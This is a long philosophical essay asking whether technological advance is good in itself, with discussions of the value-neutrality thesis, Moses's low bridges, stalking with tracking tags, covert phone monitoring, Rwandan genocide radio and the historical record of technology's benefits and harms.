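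The entry adds that if we found a shorter route from A to Z, the world would lose no value. If a pill cured toothache, we would not lose the value of all the drills we no longer needed. David Velleman makes a similar point in *Well-Being and Time*. If the value of a means added to the value of its end, we ought to pursue our ends in the most roundabout way possible, to collect more value along the way. The best way to butter toast would be with one of Rube Goldberg's contraptions.

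So we may stop asking what something is good for only when we reach something we would want even if it led to nothing else. Technical power usually fails that test, and it clearly fails in the case of the receiver.

The critic may still want a reason to believe that freedom from pain is good. This is a request for evidence, and we can meet it without a higher standard. A builder who doubts a spirit level can lay it on a shelf, note where the bubble rests, then turn the level end to end on the same spot. If the bubble settles somewhere else, the level is faulty, and the builder didn't need a perfect one to find out. Similarly, the cases we are surest of can show that a standard of value is faulty, as the dying man's morphine did for Verdon's energy scale and the case of the receiver did for Hayek's measure.

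### Must the standard be objective?

Another critic will say that values are only opinions. If so, technical power is as good a standard for measuring progress as any other.

Moral realists hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. One of them, Michael Huemer, points to the decline of torture, slavery, capital punishment and colonial rule over recent centuries, and argues that the best explanation for such a consistent shift is that liberal values are true. Catherine Wilson argued in "Moral Progress Without Moral Realism" (2010) that moral progress does not require realism. Someone who says that abolishing slavery made the world better has to hold some values and apply them honestly, but does not have to show that those values would exist in a universe without people.

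The standard only has to be outside technology, so it can still depend on what people value. Von Wright believed that things have value only if somebody confers it on them, but he still denied that greater power over nature is progress in itself. He said that whether scientific knowledge is beneficial depends on the purposes people use it for.

Without moral realism, we can't prove a determined opponent wrong. If there are no moral facts, someone who really values only technical power, and accepts that the receiver improves the world, has made no factual mistake. But few defenders of technology are like this. Most readily cite vaccines, and we can hold them to the values that make vaccines worth citing.

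Having no standard at all is also a danger. As the Stanford entry on progress points out, without one we could not call even the end of chattel slavery an improvement. Some philosophers therefore look for a fair way to choose one. Philip Kitcher thinks of moral progress as solving problems, without a final goal. He would have everyone affected by a practice discuss it with full information and mutual sympathy, and adopt the solution they could all endorse. In the case of the cameras, that means hearing from the wives and tenants as well as the householders. Elizabeth Anderson doubts that discussion is enough, because people with unaccountable power are often blind to the wrongs they do, and protest may be needed to make them face those wrongs.

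Wilkinson rejects the attempt to do without a goal, and argues that we need some account of what is desirable to tell progress from mere change. The camera example supports him. A town might end its quarrels by watching everybody so closely that nobody dared to complain, and we need to be able to say that it solved its problem badly. He builds on the work of Amy Allen, a critical theorist who holds that a standard can be binding for a particular society even though it rests on that society's history and might have been different. This is a reasonable position for someone judging cameras in her own town. It gives her less basis for judging societies with very different values, though she can still ask whether the people there who bear the burdens accept them.

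### Is getting better good in itself?

One last idea might seem to make technological advance good without an outside standard. It starts from the preference for a life that improves over one with the same good and bad days in reverse, a preference that Moore's idea of organic unities allows for. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano judged the improving sequence better, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed his view. If they are right, a civilisation that keeps advancing may have a value beyond what its inventions do for people.

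Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman test the idea on lives in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. They imagine two versions of Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. One lives forwards and has 2 units of well-being in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in old age. The other lives the same stages in reverse. Each life adds up to 52 units, so anyone who prefers the first must think improvement adds value beyond that total.

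Velleman thinks the two lives can differ in value, though he attributes the difference more to the story than to the slope. A politician who wins office after years of struggle has had his efforts rewarded. If he had won the lottery instead and retired, his fortunes might have risen just as steeply, but his struggle would have played no part in the rise. Hersch and Weltman reply that we can explain the preference for a rising life without giving any value to the slope. At any moment we would rather have good things ahead of us and bad things behind us, and a rising life offers that at every stage. But the second half of a V-shaped life offers it too, even though the life as a whole doesn't slope upwards.

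If a rising slope added value, a government could, oddly, gain some of that value by holding back a finished vaccine for ten years, because its history would then rise more steeply. Brentano's defenders can answer that the lost lives would far outweigh this gain. That is surely true, but it suggests that the extra value can't be large.

Even if the extra value is real, it can't replace a standard, because we need one to tell whether the slope rises or falls. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) describes the hypothesis as concerning a life's slope "in terms of momentary well-being". The sequence 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 counts as an improvement in Button's life only because the numbers measure something good. If they instead measured the pain that five successive versions of a thumbscrew could cause, its makers would see steady progress, while a doctor treating the victims could use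 the same numbers to show that things were getting worse.

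## Judging one technology by its uses

People can accept well-being or justice as the measure of progress and still refuse to apply it to a device. They may say that a doorbell camera is neither good nor bad, and that we should judge only the people who use it, such as the householder who deters a burglar or the jealous husband who misuses it. Philosophers call this view the value-neutrality thesis. It contains a good deal of truth, and it gives no support to the claim that technology is good in itself. But it doesn't follow that there is nothing to judge until somebody misuses the device, as people often assume.

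### The boxing teacher

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias defends teaching rhetoric, the skill of persuading a crowd. He boasts that a trained speaker could beat a doctor in a contest for the post of city physician. Since such power might alarm his listeners, he compares rhetoric with boxing. If a man trains at the wrestling school and then hits his father, nobody should hate the trainer or drive him out of the city. The trainer taught him to fight enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused what he learned. Gorgias concludes that the pupil deserves the blame, not the teacher or the skill.

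This argument is persuasive about blame, as long as the trainer did not know what the pupil intended. If the pupil had said he meant to beat his father, a trainer who kept teaching him would share the guilt. A city deciding whether to open a boxing school faces the different question of whether the school would lead to more beatings.

Socrates finds another weakness when he gets Gorgias to agree that he would teach justice to any pupil who arrived without it, and then argues that a pupil who had really learned justice would never misuse rhetoric. A company that sells surveillance software has the same problem if it tells the public that it vets its customers and then denies all responsibility when one of them turns out to be a stalker.

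Aristotle deals with the objection more briefly in his *Rhetoric*. He says that an unjust speaker can do great harm, but so can anyone who misuses a good thing other than virtue, and that the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and military skill, do the most harm when misused. The Stoics later used similar examples to argue that such things are not goods, whereas Aristotle thought they were goods that people could misuse.

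Aristotle also gave reasons to expect rhetoric to do more good than harm. He thought that what is true and just naturally tends to win when both sides argue well, and that a person who can argue either side is better able to answer a dishonest opponent. These are claims about how people will use rhetoric and with what results, and they could be false. If liars gain more from lessons in rhetoric than honest people do, his defence fails. Gorgias's excuse would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how often pupils misuse what they learn.

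### Pitt's argument for neutrality

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest modern defence of neutrality in 2014, in a chapter that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artefacts embody values in any sense worth discussing, people must be able to find those values by examining the artefacts.
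2. People can't find values by examining artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt doesn't openly defend the first premise. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless it makes some difference to people's lives. Miller also traces it to Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. If values have to move people, it is natural to think that people must be able to recognise them.

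Pitt says that nobody should define "value" in a way that rules out artefacts having values, since that would settle the dispute by stipulation. But Costa and Andrade (2024) point out in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* that his own definition does this, because it treats values as endorsements and only creatures with minds can endorse anything. Heyndels (2023) adds in *Technology and Neutrality* that Pitt has confused endorsing with what people endorse. Fairness, for example, is a value, while somebody's approval of fairness is a fact about that person.

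To support the second premise, Pitt uses an example made famous by the political theorist Langdon Winner: road bridges on Long Island that were supposedly built too low for buses because their builder was a racist. Pitt invites his critics to look at a drawing of one of these bridges and point to the racism. They can point to the figure for its height, but the drawing contains many other figures, such as the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a human value. Inspecting the finished bridge doesn't help either, he argues, because an inspector will find only bricks, stones and pavement, and values have no colour or weight.

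Pitt also argues that if artefacts embodied values, there would be too many to choose from. Everyone who helps make an artefact makes decisions that reflect what they care about, and its users have their own concerns. The president of his university may value its football stadium for its prestige, the players may see it as a step towards a professional career, and someone else may think it has no place in an institution of learning. Pitt asks whose values the stadium would embody. Costa and Andrade answer that he confuses what an artefact is for with people's reasons for making it or liking it. A chair is for sitting on, even if the carpenter made it only for the money and someone later throws it across a room. An F-16 is for fighting wars, even though, as Pitt observes, people also admire the way it flies.

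Artefacts do plainly reflect values in one way, which is why the conclusion includes the word "trivial". An engineer choosing between two methods of casting a concrete ceiling has to decide how much risk to accept for a given saving, and the ceiling reflects that decision. Pitt thinks the same is true of everything people decide, so it shows nothing special about technology. Miller replies that artefacts, unlike most decisions, are hard to reverse. The builders of the New York subway could have planned it for people who can't climb stairs. Making all of it accessible now would mean digging up much of the system and moving the water mains and cables around it, so the old decision still shuts people out even though attitudes have changed.

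### The bridges on Long Island

In his 1980 essay, Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks, built about 200 overpasses on Long Island so low that buses could not pass under them. This would have made it harder for poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach his beaches. If this is true, the low bridges had the effect of a racist law without a public debate.

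Winner got the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro interviewed Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses and said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Caro also spoke to Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed decades later how low one bridge was and measured the next one against his arm. Koppelman's account is good evidence of the height but not of the motive, and the claim about the motive depends heavily on Shapiro's account.

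Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story "counterfactual" and shows how scholars changed it as they passed it on. One German article described Moses as an architect and said that Winner had noticed the low bridges himself. A Washington Post article, quoted in the online discussion *Do artifacts have politics?*, reports that Joerges accepted that Moses was a "structural racist" but argued that parkways of the time all had low bridges. That could explain the low bridges without racist intent. But the historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances in 2017 and found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on similar roads north of the city. This supports Shapiro but doesn't prove him right, since the difference might have had other causes.

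The dispute matters a great deal for judging Moses but much less for families who would take a bus to the beach, because a bus too tall for a bridge can't pass under it, whatever the engineer was told. To judge the bridges by their effects, we would need to know how many people would have come by bus and whether they had another way to get there.

### Dikes, benches and death camps

The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes gave a more careful account in 2014 of when an artefact embodies a value. The artefact must be able to serve the value, and it must have that ability because its designers intended it. A sea dike meets both conditions, since its designers built it to keep people safe from floods and it does. A kitchen knife can cut vegetables that keep someone healthy, or be used in a murder, but its function is only to cut, so on this account it embodies neither the good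 of health nor the wrong of murder. Van de Poel and Kroes think we can separate the knife's function from the good it serves, whereas protection from floods is hardly different from safety.

Miller wants a way to find such values in the object. He proposes that an artefact may be said to embody a value if three things are true: its function relates to that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example. The bars make it hard to lie down, and when we ask why they are there, we find that the bench is meant to keep homeless people from sleeping on it.

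The words "no other reasonable justification" make the principle demanding. If the bars also help frail people to stand up, the bench no longer meets the condition. The bridges meet it only if Joerges is wrong. Miller offers the principle as a sufficient condition, so a device that doesn't meet it may still embody a value.

Eric Katz's 2005 work on the Nazi death camps presents the strongest challenge to the view that technology is neutral. Katz shows that the camps' equipment differed from that of an ordinary crematorium. The furnaces had extra chambers to burn more bodies, and they lacked decoration. They did not keep different people's ashes apart, because no mourners would collect them. The layout of the gas chambers let guards kill quickly and in secret. Katz concludes that the evil was part of the equipment's design, not only of its use.

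Heyndels agrees that artefacts can embody values but thinks that Miller answers Pitt badly. Miller says that a danger sign conveys the value of safety, and that its message can't exist without paint or metal to carry it. Heyndels objects that Pitt can accept this and still deny that the paint itself embodies that value. Miller also argues that some values work because people fail to notice them, as with the bars on the bench. But Pitt's premise requires only that somebody could find the value, and showing that most people miss it doesn't show that nobody could find it.

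Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as nothing but physical objects. A hammer, unlike a stone, can be defective, because it is for something. A description of only its shape and weight leaves out what makes it a hammer. People do find out what things are for. Biologists work out the functions of a bird's features, and historians study letters and interviews to learn why someone built a bridge, as Caro and Joerges did. If we can establish that a furnace was for destroying the bodies of murdered people, we don't also need to find evil on the blueprint.

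He also accepts that an artefact's function can change. Alfred Nobel probably didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but armies wanted it for that, and their demand helps explain why firms kept making it. An artefact can also have a function that nobody intended. In 2009 a video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels thinks that such a camera goes against fairness even if its makers meant no harm.

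### Is the camp evil, or only a means to evil?

Steyn defends the intrinsic value of technology but accepts that technology is neutral with respect to moral values. He says a death camp has an extremely high instrumental disvalue, meaning that it is a very effective means to something terrible. Speed bumps are likewise a means to road safety. If they turned out to damage cars and cause more accidents than they prevented, nobody would still say they embodied safety, so their value must have come from their effects. He treats them like microscopes, which are valuable because they help people learn.

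This seems right about speed bumps. It can also explain what is wrong with the camps, since a thing can be so closely fitted to one terrible purpose that we need to know little else about it. Katz shows that the designers of the furnaces had mass murder in mind, but Steyn can accept that, so the evidence is compatible with either description.

Miller thinks there is still a practical difference. He imagines that most of humanity has turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors are considering death camps for them. If such camps are neutral, he says, it may be permissible to build them, but if they are evil, nobody should build them even in an emergency. He also thinks that neutrality commits people to finding good uses for death camps, which engineers would then have to weigh against the bad ones. It doesn't, because a defender of neutrality can refuse to build something that has no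 good uses, such as the imaginary receiver that can only help a stalker.

Miller is more convincing when he describes how people use the thesis. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed at Nuremberg that he had dealt only with technical matters. In his memoirs he admitted exploiting technicians who were so devoted to their tasks, and so sure that technology was morally neutral, that they had no scruples about their work. Pitt makes the opposite accusation, that people who blame machines are trying to escape responsibility for what they did with them. People do evade responsibility in both ways, but that doesn't show whether the thesis is true.

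*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) says that hardly anyone but Pitt takes the neutrality thesis literally, as a claim about whether values are somewhere inside an object. Most scholars ask a more useful question, which is whether a design, by itself, gives good reason to expect effects that fit some value. On that reading, neutrality is false of death camps and dikes and nearly true of bricks, with most things somewhere in between. The paper focuses on AI systems that pursue goals without supervision. Pitt's point that a bridge never decides anything doesn't apply to these systems, and the paper reports that in tests in text-based games, systems with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than systems without one.

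### Neither side makes advance good in itself

Even if technology isn't neutral, it need not be good. If a dike embodies safety, then by the same reasoning a gas chamber embodies murder. A faster gas chamber would be a technological advance and, on Katz's view, would have more evil in it. So if artefacts do embody values, whether an advance is good depends on which values it embodies, and we need a standard outside technology to tell the good values from the bad.

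If artefacts are neutral, the claim still fails, because a thing that is neither good nor bad isn't good in itself. People often credit technology for vaccines and electric light, but when somebody mentions stalkerware, they say that technology is only a tool and blame the user. By that reasoning, the credit for vaccines belongs to the doctors and nurses who give them. A speaker can divide credit and blame among makers, devices and users in whatever way seems fair, but has to divide both the same way. Steyn avoids this inconsistency because he holds that technology's value comes from choice and achievement, so he would find it in weapons as well.

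### How to judge a device before it does harm

We can now set aside the question of where values are located. Whether a device is evil or only a means to evil, anyone deciding whether to make it, sell it, buy it or ban it needs to know what is likely to happen. The following steps help to estimate that:

1. List the uses, including those the maker would prefer not to mention.
2. Estimate how common each use is and how much good or harm it does, by whatever standard one has chosen.
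3. Compare this with what the same people would do without the device.
4. Ask which changes to the design would increase the good uses or reduce the bad ones.

The third step, asking what would have happened without the technology, is the easiest to forget. If burglars who can't buy a lock pick break a window instead, lock picks cause fewer burglaries than the number committed with them. The same correction applies to benefits. A parcel firm may claim that its new app helps a million people a day find their parcels, when most of them would have found the parcels on the doorstep anyway.

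### Bluetooth trackers

Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in 2021 for $29, is a disc about the size of a large coin. Other people's iPhones pick up its short-range radio signal and report its location, so its owner can see roughly where it is on a map. Several other firms sell similar tags.

People attach tracking devices to keys, suitcases, bicycles and pets. Families use them to look after relatives with dementia who may wander off. Thieves have hidden them on expensive cars to find and steal the cars later. Stalkers slip them into bags or fix them under cars.

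It is hard to say how common stalking with tags is. In 2022 reporters at Motherboard, a technology site, asked dozens of American police forces for reports from an eight-month period that mentioned AirTags. Eight forces supplied 150 reports. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because she had been warned that somebody else's tag was travelling with her, and about half of those women suspected a particular man, often a former partner. The reports show that such stalking happens, but they come from only a few cities, and a woman who never found the tag could not report it.

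Stalking is so common that tags could affect thousands of people even if they made it only slightly easier. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019, and that only 29% of them reported it to the police. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated about 1.4 million victims in the year to March 2025. Most stalking doesn't involve a tag, and the American figure is from two years before the AirTag existed.

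The good and bad uses also differ greatly in how much they matter to the people concerned. Finding one's keys saves a few annoying minutes, while being followed can mean moving house, giving up a job or being killed. An enormous number of people would have to be saved those few minutes to make up for one murder.

Without tags, some of the stalkers would use something else. Satellite trackers were on sale long before 2021, though they cost more, needed charging and often required a subscription. A cheap tag could therefore lead more stalkers to track their victims, but it could also draw some away from other devices. That makes the alerts important, because an ordinary satellite tracker doesn't warn the person carrying it.

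Suppose, with invented figures, that 7,000 people are using satellite trackers to follow somebody. When tags go on sale, 3,000 of them switch to tags, and another 3,000 people, who would never have used a satellite tracker, start following somebody with a tag. If the tags give no warning, 10,000 victims are now being tracked without knowing it. If warnings expose two-thirds of the tags within a day, that number falls to 6,000, which is lower than before tags existed.

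| Situation | Satellite trackers | Tags not found within a day | Victims tracked for more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags on sale | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Tags without warnings | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Tags with warnings | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Tags with warnings, and the 3,000 switch back | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

The last row allows for stalkers who learn about the warnings and go back to satellite trackers. The warnings still help, but the victims are worse off than if nobody had sold tags. Which row is closest to the truth depends on facts about stalkers that somebody would have to find out, not on what Apple intended or whether a tag can embody a value.

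Apple has changed the mix of uses by redesigning the AirTag. At first, a tag away from its owner waited three days before making a sound. Within months, Apple cut this to a random time between 8 and 24 hours. Android phones did not give automatic warnings about AirTags until 2023, and in May 2024 Apple and Google introduced a common standard that lets both kinds of phone warn about compatible tags of any make. A stalker can still disable the speaker, and a victim with an old phone or none may never see a warning.

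The warnings also help thieves, because they reveal that a stolen bicycle has a tracker on it. In 2023 Tile, a rival maker, introduced an anti-theft mode that hides its tags from people who scan for unknown trackers. Customers who want it have to prove their identity and agree to a large penalty if a court convicts them of using the tag for stalking. The mode makes the tag better for catching thieves and, if the penalty doesn't deter stalkers, better for stalking too, so whether it improves the tag depends on who is using it and for what.

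### Covert monitoring software

Phone-monitoring software can let one person see another's messages, calls, photographs and location. The buyer usually needs a few minutes alone with the phone to install it. Sellers often recommend it to worried parents and to employers who lend phones to their staff, but abusive people also use it to spy on their partners.

In 2023 the security firm Kaspersky found stalkerware on the phones of 31,031 of its users, up from 29,312 the year before. The true number must be higher, because Kaspersky can only count phones that run its own products. A rise of this size might also reflect better detection or a change in the number of customers.

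The harm is often worse than with a tag. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may use her phone to contact a refuge, a lawyer and a friend with a spare room, and the software can show him all of it. It can also put her at risk from strangers. When the US Federal Trade Commission banned the app SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business in 2021, it alleged that poor security had exposed the stolen information to hackers.

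Without it, a jealous husband might still demand his wife's password or read her phone while she slept, but he couldn't read it all day from his office without her noticing. A parent who wants to limit a child's screen time or know when she gets to school has other choices, including the controls that come with most phones, which the child can see.

The feature that matters most is concealment. Some of these apps hide their icon, and the Commission said that SpyFone gave buyers instructions for hiding the app from the phone's owner. Miller's principle works well here. A parent who has told her daughter about the app doesn't need it to be invisible, but a husband spying on his wife does. Concealment does have some other justification, since a parent might secretly investigate a stranger's messages to a child. But it is enough to ask Swoboda and Lauwaert's question, because the design alone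 gives us good reason to expect that many buyers will be spying on adults.

An obvious change would be a notice on the screen that nobody can remove, telling the phone's user that somebody is monitoring it. Honest parents and employers would lose very little, but the husband would lose nearly everything he paid for. If a seller refuses to add the notice because customers would leave, many of those customers probably want to monitor people secretly.

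The comparison also shows that the two products should not be treated alike just because both can be misused. A ban on tags would take something useful from many people who have never followed anyone, and would do little about satellite trackers. If hidden monitoring of adults were banned, people with legitimate uses would lose very little.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

We have to guess what people would have done without tags and phone software, but the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure this for one use of radio. In 1993 a private Rwandan station known as RTLM began broadcasting hatred of the Tutsi minority. During the genocide that began in April 1994, when Hutu extremists organised the murder of hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, the station urged its listeners to join in the killing.

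Comparing villages that could hear RTLM with villages that couldn't might mislead, because villages near a transmitter tend to be near a town as well, and there may have been more killing there for other reasons. But Rwanda is extremely hilly, so two villages at the same distance from a transmitter may have very different reception because a hill stands between one of them and the mast. Yanagizawa-Drott used these differences in his 2014 article on propaganda and conflict. He calculated from terrain maps how much of each village the signal would have reached, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude, population density and distance from roads, among other things. The remaining differences in reception should be close to accidental.

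He measured violence by the number of people in each village whom Rwanda's local courts, known as gacaca, later prosecuted. He found that the courts prosecuted more militia members and more ordinary civilians where reception was better. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages close to those with good reception, and he estimated that these indirect effects accounted for more of that violence than listening itself.

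Other scholars doubt that radio mattered so much. The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed about 200 confessed killers, argued in 2007 that the timing and places of the violence didn't match the broadcasts well, and that most of the men had joined because other men recruited and pressured them face to face. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 to drawing conclusions from signal coverage, because people who can receive a station may not listen to it. The court records are also an imperfect measure, because people in some villages may have been more willing to accuse their neighbours than people in others.

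Straus's and Yanagizawa-Drott's findings are closer than they seem. If RTLM accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine-tenths would have taken part without it, so most perpetrators could truthfully say that radio was not the reason. The indirect effects also fit Straus's interviews, because a man might have joined after a visit from militia members who had been listening. Danning's objection is harder to answer without good evidence of who listened to what.

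The estimate compares better and worse reception of one station, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't measure the overall effect of radio. Without RTLM, the organisers might have held more meetings, and the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, also carried calls to violence. The estimate also leaves out everything else people hear on the radio. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck later ran an experiment in Rwanda in which groups of people listened for a year to one of two soap operas, one about reconciliation and the other about health. In results published in 2009, those who heard the reconciliation story were more willing to disagree openly with their neighbours and to cooperate, though their personal beliefs had changed little.

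The two programmes could have reached people through the same radio sets. A clearer signal would have carried either of them further, and if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, better reception of RTLM in 1994 led to more killing. Stopping the broadcasts might have reduced the killing, but changing the sets in people's homes would have made little difference. American officials considered jamming the station during the genocide and decided against it, partly because they estimated it would cost about $8,500 per hour of flying.

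### Counting only the intended uses

Makers naturally describe a device by the uses they intend for it, and it is easy to consider only those. A firm that designs a tracking tag for finding lost keys may not ask whether a man could hide one in his former wife's handbag to follow her. Van de Poel and Kroes had good reason to mention designers' intentions, since they wanted to know which values an artefact embodies. But anyone deciding whether to allow the artefact also has to consider its other uses.

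Critics of technology can make the same mistake. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's remark that people invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and now use it to deliver pizzas. If we judged GPS only by its original purpose, we would leave out the ambulance drivers who use it to find patients.

One sign of this mistake is that every use on the list would look good in an advertisement. Another is that everyone on it is a customer. The remedy is to ask those who deal with the results, such as refuges, hospitals and the police, and to consider who might be affected by the device without having bought it. Even then the list will be incomplete, because people also find uses that nobody foresaw.

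### "It depends on how you use it"

Heyndels also reports Noam Chomsky's remark that technology is like a hammer, which doesn't care whether somebody uses it to build a house or crush a skull. The same is true of thumbscrews, but we can still predict that people will mostly use hammers to drive nails and thumbscrews to torture.

If a device is good or bad depending on its use, we need to find out how people will use it, rather than end the discussion there. Whether a bridge will stand likewise depends on the traffic that crosses it, so an engineer finds out how many lorries there will be and how heavy they are, and then does the calculation.

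Someone who has stopped thinking too early will usually resist being asked roughly what share of buyers will use a hidden monitoring app on an adult who hasn't agreed to it, while someone still thinking will offer a guess or suggest how to get one. A person who only repeats that any tool can be misused is treating the possibility of misuse as the same for every tool, which few people believe in practice. A pharmacy lets anyone pick up a box of plasters but locks up the morphine, although whether either does any good depends on how people use it.

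## Judging technological advance as a whole

People can judge a device by listing its uses and estimating how common each will be if they have long experience to draw on, or if the device does something simple, such as reporting its location. Pharmacists know to lock up morphine, for example, because doctors have had two centuries to learn its effects. With a new discovery, the people who must decide may have no idea which uses to list.

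### Why judging one device at a time may not be enough

In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley found that a family of gases called CFCs made excellent refrigerants. Most refrigerators at the time contained poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks had killed whole families. If Midgley had carefully listed the likely effects of CFCs, he would have correctly concluded that they would save lives. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs were also drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Midgley could not have listed this effect, because scientists had no good theory of how the ozone layer forms until 1930.

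Sometimes people can foresee a technology's good and harmful uses but can't separate them. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser made this way now helps grow food for roughly half the world's people. The same process also allowed Germany to keep making explosives in the First World War after the British navy cut off its nitrate imports from Chile. Anyone who wanted the fertiliser without the explosives would have had to inspect the factories, because both start from the same reaction.

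Most discoveries are further from practical use than Haber's was. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reports that about a quarter of patents cite a scientific article, and that many more build on a patent that does. He estimates that a basic discovery usually takes about 20 years to affect technology in rich countries. Anyone who wanted to judge a discovery by the technology it led to would have to wait that long to start.

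By the time people know what a technology does, it may be too late to change course. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people can control a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do, but once they know, its makers and users have an interest in keeping it. This doesn't always prevent change. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But knowledge is harder to control than the sale of a gas, because nobody can withdraw a method for making a virus deadlier once a scientist has published it.

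People who fund research or decide how fast an entire field should move often have to judge technological advance as a whole. It therefore matters a great deal to them whether the tendency claim is true, that is, whether technological advances have mostly done more good than harm and will continue to do so.

### The record so far

The first half of the claim, about the past, has strong evidence behind it.

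| Measure, worldwide | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 56.1 years (1970) | 72.8 years (2019) |
| Children who die before the age of five | 1 in 11 (1990) | 1 in 27 (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | more than 4 in 10 (1990) | 1 in 10 (2025) |
| Income per person, in 2017 dollars | 5,760 (1970) | 16,552 (2019) |

Clancy gives the figures for life expectancy and income. The estimates of child deaths come from the United Nations, and the estimates of poverty come from the World Bank, which counts people as poor if they live on less than $3 a day. Life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900. It fell during the Covid pandemic but had recovered to about 73 by 2024.

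The harm is also enormous. At least 60 million people died in the Second World War, which armies fought with tanks, bombers and finally two atomic bombs. Nine countries now hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. In 1984 gas leaking from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A cigarette-rolling machine patented in 1881 made cigarettes so cheap that smoking became a mass habit, and tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization attributes about 4 million deaths a year to outdoor air pollution, much of it from engines, power stations and factories. It attributes about 3 million more to household smoke, mostly from cooking on open fires and simple stoves, which is a reason to want more technology in those homes.

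For deaths, statisticians have weighed one list against the other by calculating life expectancy, which reflects both the people killed by bombs, cigarettes and dirty air and the people saved by vaccines. It rose by more than 40 years over a period that included all the deaths described above. Anyone who thinks technology has taken more human life than it has saved needs another explanation for that rise.

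Part of the gain in life expectancy has other explanations. Clancy's starting assumption is that science accounts for about 56% of the gains, half of them directly and the rest through economic growth. Researchers who studied deaths among young children credited "technical progress" with 68 to 80% of the improvement, but they used that label for whatever income, girls' schooling and the number of doctors didn't explain. Some of that remainder may have had nothing to do with technology. Wars have other causes too, so a fair reckoning would also reduce the share of the harm that we blame on weapons.

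The figures also leave out harm that does not shorten human lives. Farmers now raise and kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens in crowded sheds that would be impossible without modern breeding, drugs and ventilation. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an essay that defends faster technology, admits in a footnote that technology may have done far more harm than good if animals count. Someone who judges only by human well-being can accept the first half of the tendency claim with some confidence, but the claim is much harder to judge for anyone who gives even a small weight to animal suffering.

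Finally, the record can't include harm that hasn't happened yet. The warheads have killed nobody since 1945, so they hardly show up in the figures. Most of the warming from the carbon dioxide already in the air will affect people later.

### What an optimist has to show

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher sets out what is needed to get from a record like this to optimism about technology. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. For him, improvement alone isn't enough, since an extra ice cream a week for everybody would make a mostly miserable life better without giving anyone grounds for optimism. Techno-optimism is therefore stronger than the tendency claim in one respect, because technology could do more good than harm in a world that remained mostly bad.

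Danaher thinks the argument needs four premises:

1. The facts premise describes how things are, or how they will be.
2. The values premise says which criteria decide whether things are good.
3. The evaluation premise says that good prevails over bad when we judge those facts by those criteria.
4. The technology premise says that technology plays a key role in making this so.

People disagree about values, as the council did about its cameras. Danaher suggests that an optimist can get round this by showing that things have improved by many standards at once, as the psychologist Steven Pinker tries to do with health, wealth, education and democracy, among others. A critic would then have to accept the conclusion or say that none of these matters. This is a good strategy against somebody who merely prefers one item on Pinker's list to another, but it fails against somebody whose standard is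 missing from the list. The welfare of farm animals, for example, would be a serious omission.

Another critic says that people get used to every improvement and soon want more, so they end up no happier. Danaher replies that this is true, at most, of how satisfied people feel. A woman whose three children all survive infancy may come to take their survival for granted, but it is still better that they survived.

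Other critics dispute the optimists' facts. Optimists point out that industry is learning to do more with less. They cite, for example, the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and less than 13 grams by 2011. Critics answer that the number of cans also matters, and that people's total use of materials keeps rising. More research could in principle settle this dispute.

The technology premise is weaker. A new device can do harm as easily as good, so technology can't make good prevail unless something selects the better ideas. Danaher says that markets, elections, scientific institutions, and laws and regulators do this at present. Markets favour what is profitable and voters favour what is popular, and he notes that none of the four selects specifically for what benefits people. If past inventions have mostly been beneficial, it is partly because people built institutions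 that discarded some of the bad ones. A country that weakened those institutions could not assume that its future inventions would be as beneficial.

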